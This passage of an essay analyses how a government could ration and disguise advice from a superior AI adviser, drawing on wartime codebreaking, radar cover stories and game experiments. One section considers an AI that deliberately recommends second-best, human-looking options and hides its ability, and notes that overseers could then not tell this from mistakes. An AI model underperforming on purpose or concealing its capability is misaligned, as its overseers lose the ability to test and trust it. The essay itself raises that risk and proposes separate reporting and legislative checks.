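Wang's cut-offs can be converted into rough lengths of time. Suppose the lead has the same chance of ending after each decision and the holder cares about nothing else in the future. A discount factor of 0.618 then corresponds to a lead that lasts about 2.6 decisions on average, and 0.819 to one that lasts about 5.5. For a government that makes three major decisions a year, that is about 10 months and 22 months. With a lead of only six months, it would face one or two such decisions and should take the AI's advice on each. A state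 that routes a convoy every day would make about 180 decisions in the same six months, so it should ration its successes.

A rival's own research can also make waiting dangerous. In *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace*, Schramm, Alderson and colleagues (2012) imagine two countries searching for the same software flaw. A weapon that exploits the flaw usually becomes more effective the longer its owner develops it, but becomes worthless if the other side finds the flaw first. In one of their examples, a country that has to wait more than nine periods before acting cannot make up for the delay, however good it is at finding flaws. They assume each side knows at once when the other has found the flaw. But a government would rarely know when a rival had matched its AI, so it might keep saving an advantage that no longer existed.

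Competition among several holders would encourage early use too. Axelrod and Iliev argue that as the market for undiscovered software flaws grows, someone else is more likely to find any given flaw, so owners should use their flaws sooner. Wang expects something similar when several players know the same weakness, because each fears that another will use it first, even though all of them might gain by holding back. If two countries' AIs had both noticed the same habit in a third country's negotiators, neither country could keep that knowledge secret just by choosing not to use it.

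## Ways to disguise where the advice came from, and their costs

Rationing the advice limits how many suspicious successes a rival sees. The holder can also make each success look as if something else produced it. Every disguise either reduces the value the holder gets from the advice or weakens trust among people on the holder's own side. The historical examples come from codebreaking and radar, so applying them to an advisory AI is an inference.

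### Crediting a spy, a new staff or a gifted minister

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain's codebreakers in Room 40 read his telegram, and Britain wanted Washington to see it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, Britain had to hide its codebreaking from Germany, hide from the Americans that it was monitoring their diplomatic cable, and still convince them that the message was genuine.

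British intelligence bribed a telegraph company employee in Mexico for a copy of the Zimmermann telegram that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded. That copy was in an older code, which Britain was willing to lose the ability to read. The Americans could find the same message in an American telegraph company's records and check it for themselves. The public heard that a British agent had stolen an uncoded version in Mexico. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, Britain wanted the Germans, too, to suspect a leak in Mexico.

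The story was believable because a thief could have stolen such a document. A government could similarly let a rival think that a spy had revealed its final offer in a negotiation. But spies supply facts, so the spy story would not explain as well why the government keeps choosing the right moment to settle. The rival might also punish an innocent official, or guard its plans more closely, as the CIA did before it found Ames.

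A reformed staff would better explain good judgement across many subjects. The holder could open a planning school or reorganise its foreign ministry, but it would have to do this before following the AI's advice, because a rival comparing dates would notice if its decisions improved before the reform. The reform would need to be real enough to convince visiting diplomats, which would cost money but might also make the staff better. The holder could instead credit luck, which takes no preparation but becomes harder to believe as successes accumulate.

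Leaders who take credit for an AI's advice would provide a cover story without being asked. Ultra gave generals the same chance to take credit. Fandom's *Battle of Alam el Halfa* notes that Ultra had warned General Montgomery of Rommel's plans before the German attack in Egypt in August 1942. The official despatch in The Gazette, published while Ultra was still secret, describes how commanders expected an outflanking move to the south and sent a fresh division to strengthen the ridge there. Readers who didn't know about Ultra would have credited experienced generals with a sound forecast, which a good general might have made without it.

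This cover works only while the minister is in office. If his successor does equally well, a rival will look for something the two have in common. A minister who has accepted years of praise may also come to believe he earned it, and start overruling the AI.

### Carrots and night fighters

In the winter of 1940–41, British night fighters began carrying radar good enough to find German bombers in the dark, and Britain tried to hide this by crediting a gifted pilot. John Cunningham, aged 23, shot down a bomber with the radar on 19 November 1940 and had 12 successful combats by the following May. Smithsonian magazine's *Cat's Eyes* quotes him recalling that the Air Ministry gave him that nickname "to cover up the fact that we were flying aircraft with radar". The food minister, Lord Woolton, told the public that Cunningham owed his eyesight to carrots.

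Little evidence suggests that the Germans believed the carrot story. John Stolarczyk, who runs an online carrot museum and has studied the wartime files, thinks the government meant to protect the radar. But he says in Smithsonian magazine's *Carrots Can’t Help You See in the Dark* that he has "no evidence they fell for it", and he calls stories that the Germans fed carrots to their own pilots apocryphal. German aircrew wondered why raids on Britain had become more dangerous, but they doubted that carrots were the reason.

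Bryan Legate, a curator at the Royal Air Force Museum, doubts that Britain even aimed the story at Germany. He points out that German intelligence knew about the ground radar stations and would not have been surprised to find radar in aircraft. The RAF confirmed that Germany had its own airborne radar just by flying a bomber over France with commercial radios on board.

Cunningham's account is good evidence that the Air Ministry tried to deceive someone, but he was in no position to know whether it worked. The people who most clearly believed the message about carrots were British. The government had a separate reason to praise carrots, since sugar, bacon and butter were scarce and by 1942 the country had a surplus of 100,000 tons of carrots.

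Sharp eyesight could explain one pilot's record, but not why a whole force improved at about the same time. Similarly, a brilliant foreign minister would not easily explain why a government suddenly did better in trade, defence and diplomacy together.

### Choosing the second-best option

Some good advice looks too strange for any of these explanations. AlphaGo's makers put the chance of a human playing its 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026). Suppose a government made a choice that rare for a human, and a rival was sure that an AI would have recommended it. Seeing that one choice would raise the rival's estimate that the government had such an AI from 1% to about 99%. The government might be wiser to take its second-best option.

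An AI could perhaps make this trade itself, by treating exposure as a cost. Nobody appears to have built an adviser that does so, but the penalty that kept Cicero's moves close to human play in Diplomacy comes near to it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had worked out a penalty of this kind. For a single definite choice, it gives:

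score = value − λ × ln(1 ÷ h)

Here h is the chance that a person would make the same choice, and λ sets how much looking human matters. The table applies the formula to three invented options.

| Option | Value | Chance a person would choose it | Score if λ is 0.1 | Score if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 8 | 0.01% | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Less common | 6 | 30% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 60% | 4.9 | 4.7 |

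With a small penalty the program picks the strange option, and once λ passes about 0.25 it switches to the less common one. If an AI would certainly make the choice, ln(1 ÷ h) is the evidence the choice gives a rival. On this scale, 4.6 takes a rival from 1% to even odds, and the strange option supplies 9.2 while the less common one supplies 1.2. λ is how much value a holder worried about exposure would give up to avoid giving a rival one more unit of evidence.

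Jacob and colleagues tested their program in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. With a fairly heavy penalty for departing from human play, it predicted human moves about as well as a program that only imitated people, and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much lighter penalty, it scored about 5% more than similar programs with no penalty and still played more like a person than they did.

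Results from the game Diplomacy probably understate how much effectiveness a government would lose by disguising an AI's advice. Programs that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they copy, so beating one by a wide margin doesn't require superhuman play. Diplomacy also rewards players for fitting in with the others.

An advisory AI would also need a good model of what an unaided government would do. Chess has a comparable model of human play because players have left records of millions of games. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, combined such a model with a superhuman engine and correctly predicted 66.1% of the moves of elite players in fast online games, up from 60.1% for the human model alone. Foreign ministries have left no comparable record. A rival with a better model of normal statecraft than the holder's could also see through the disguise.

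If an AI adviser took the risk of exposure into account, the people it advised could not tell a deliberate second-best recommendation from a mistake. They should therefore also ask for the AI's best option, with the harm from exposure listed separately, so that they can see how much they give up by disguising the advice. Training an AI to hide its ability might also make it harder for its own overseers to test.

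### Failing on purpose

The holder can also ignore the advice on minor matters and accept some avoidable failures. This sacrifices little if a few decisions bring most of the benefit, as a few well-timed engine moves did in Keren's chess experiments.

People may find it hard to pass up a success they can see. Wang describes a 2023 experiment by Natalie Lee on this temptation, a two-round game of hide-and-seek. The seeker has a known chance of being informed, meaning they can see where the hider has gone before choosing where to look. In each round, finding the hider helps the seeker and hurts the hider. The hider can leave after the first round.

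In Lee's analysis, an informed seeker takes the first success if it is worth a lot, but does better to behave like an uninformed one and wait for the second round if it is worth little. For example, if the first success is worth 1, the second is worth 5, and the hider always leaves after being found, the seeker gets 5 by deliberately missing the first success and only 1 by taking it.

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, measured how well people resist this kind of temptation. Volunteers at the University of Strasbourg played one to five rounds of a game with the same structure as the earlier fishing game, earning 10 points for each success. Until the last round, the informed player should again choose almost as if ignorant, picking the better of two options about half the time.

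The 33 informed players picked it too often. In five-round games, they chose it 58% of the time in the first round, then 71%, 74% and 85% in the next three. Across games of all lengths, they chose it 58% to 89% of the time in rounds before the last. When neither player had the information, the rate stayed between 43% and 57%.

The players' impatience lowered their scores in the five-round games. They averaged 2.65 points a round, compared with 3.07 for the best possible play and 2.10 for players with no information. Someone who used the secret every time against an alert opponent would have averaged only 1 point. The players seem to have understood this danger, because they held back more when more rounds remained.

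### Pretending not to know

Mazor et al. (2026) found that people can be very good at pretending not to know something. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, 1,001 adults played online versions of Battleship, where players search a grid for hidden ships, or Hangman, where they guess a word letter by letter. Each person played five normal games and five in which they could see the answer but had to play as if they couldn't. They earned a bonus for being convincing.

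In Battleship the pretenders took about 16 guesses, almost exactly as many as when they played normally. In Hangman they made about one more wrong guess per word, but still made more mistakes on the words that really were harder. Afterwards the participants watched replays of other people's games and tried to spot the pretence. They were right 51% of the time in both games, no better than chance.

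A simple program did better using only three measures: how long players took to decide, how sensible their guesses were, and how many guesses made no sense. In Battleship, it picked the pretender out of a pair 72% of the time. In Hangman, where it classified one game at a time, it was right 60% of the time.

The pretenders left several traces. In Battleship, players normally made successful guesses about a tenth of a second faster than misses, but pretenders exaggerated the gap to nearly three tenths. Their number of misses also varied much less from game to game than in normal play, with a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 2.6 in Battleship. In Hangman, they tended to open with the same letter whatever the word looked like.

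Knowing the answer also made it harder to imagine the mistake people would ordinarily make. When people who didn't know the answer tried to complete the fruit name "_A_A_A", 90% guessed B or N because they thought of a banana. Only 29% of people who knew the word was PAPAYA but pretended not to guessed either letter. Many avoided P but forgot that other people would have thought of bananas.

The two experiments are compatible. In the Strasbourg experiment, hiding the secret meant giving up points immediately, whereas Mazor's pretenders were paid to look ignorant and lost nothing by guessing badly. Governments may therefore be able to feign ignorance but be unwilling to accept the losses. A minister who knows which offer would win a concession would have to forgo it while opponents at home called him incompetent. The games differ in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative.

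A rival with years of records and good analysts would resemble the computer program more than the people watching replays. If a government has 20 trade disputes a year and normally wins half, winning 9, 10 or 11 looks unremarkable in any one year, but an honest government would stay within that range for ten years in a row only about once in 1,100 times. The holder would do better to choose its failures by a random draw, or to leave some decisions to staff who have never seen the AI's advice and so don't have to pretend.

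### Waiting, or acting out of sight

Delay hides how quickly the holder worked something out. If a government answers a 300-page draft treaty with an excellent counter-offer the next morning, a rival will suspect that an AI helped. Waiting three weeks would remove that clue with little harm to the holder. The holder could also wait for a public event, such as an election or a new economic report, that gives it an ordinary reason to act.

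Britain waited about six weeks after getting the Zimmermann telegram before telling the Americans, by the count in a lecture that NSA preserved. The United States broke off relations with Germany over unrestricted submarine warfare more than two weeks before that wait ended, and the British hoped it would enter the war without seeing the telegram. When it didn't, they handed the message over on 22 February.

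They could wait because the telegram still mattered in late February. Much advice loses its value faster than that, and the AI that gave it may also soon lose its advantage over other systems. If the holder's lead is only five or six months, a three-month delay uses up at least half of it.

Another way to avoid suspicion is to use the AI only for choices that rivals can't see. It could help a government decide where to send its spies, which secret research to fund, or how little to accept in a negotiation. It could also talk leaders out of mistakes, such as proposing a disastrous treaty. Rivals can't see a mistake that was never made, although they might eventually notice that the government makes fewer disastrous mistakes than others do.

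The holder would give up the AI's help with public offers, threats and alliances, where that help may be most valuable. The results of hidden choices also tend to become visible eventually, since an army that has chosen the right weapons for ten years will look different from one that hasn't.

### The cost at home

A public cover story meant for rivals also reaches the holder's own voters. They may re-elect a leader for judgement that was an AI's, and legislators may fund a planning school that had no part in the strategy credited to it. The story can also mislead officials, as when British staff discarded good intelligence because they distrusted its supposed source, an imaginary spy called Boniface.

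Allies have their own reasons to object. When Britain gave the Americans the Zimmermann telegram, it was hiding that it monitored their cable. Some doubts also remain after secrecy is no longer needed. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), a British government history blog, notes that some people still question whether the telegram was genuine.

Secrecy also makes the AI's mistakes harder to find. If a policy fails and everyone thinks the minister devised it, an inquiry will examine the minister. It may recommend replacing him and leave the faulty AI in place, much as German investigators suspected traitors and radar and left their broken cipher in use. Secrecy also means that fewer outside experts can test the advice. Kokotajlo makes a similar complaint about companies that develop AI in secret.

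Telling more people the secret allows more checking but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking the secret each year. The chance of a leak within five years is about 22% with five people and about 63% with 20. These figures assume that each person's chance of leaking is independent of the others', but a leader who is careless with one secret may make everyone around him careless too.

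The case against disguise is that its costs at home are fairly certain, while its benefits are speculative. Germany misread the evidence that Enigma had been broken largely because of what it already believed. The carrot story visibly affected the British public but had no proven effect on the enemy. A disguise can also hide the AI from the people best placed to notice that its advice is bad. And a government could use national security as an excuse to avoid questions about who is making its decisions.

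Defenders of secrecy can point to Ultra, which Britain kept from the public and nearly all of its own officials. The secret helped to save hundreds of ships. The leak figures may also be too pessimistic. If each of 5,000 people had a 1% yearly chance of talking, there would be a leak about once a week, yet the public learned the full story only decades after the war. Leaks don't always do harm, either. In 1943, the German navy received a warning from inside the US Navy Department and explained it away.

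The wartime precedent fits an advisory AI less well than it appears to. A decrypt that gave a U-boat's position would soon prove right or wrong, so a small group could judge the source for itself. Advice about an alliance may take decades to judge, which makes independent criticism more valuable. Britain could also eventually tell the truth after the war ended, whereas competition between great powers may continue indefinitely.

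These objections are strongest against hiding the AI's existence. A government could admit that its leaders consult AI but keep the AI's specific findings secret. It could also let a small committee of legislators compare the AI's original advice with what ministers did. If each person's yearly chance of leaking were 0.1%, adding ten legislators to the 20 people who already know would raise the chance of a leak within five years from about 10% to 14%. That added risk seems worth accepting to have someone outside the government check the advice.
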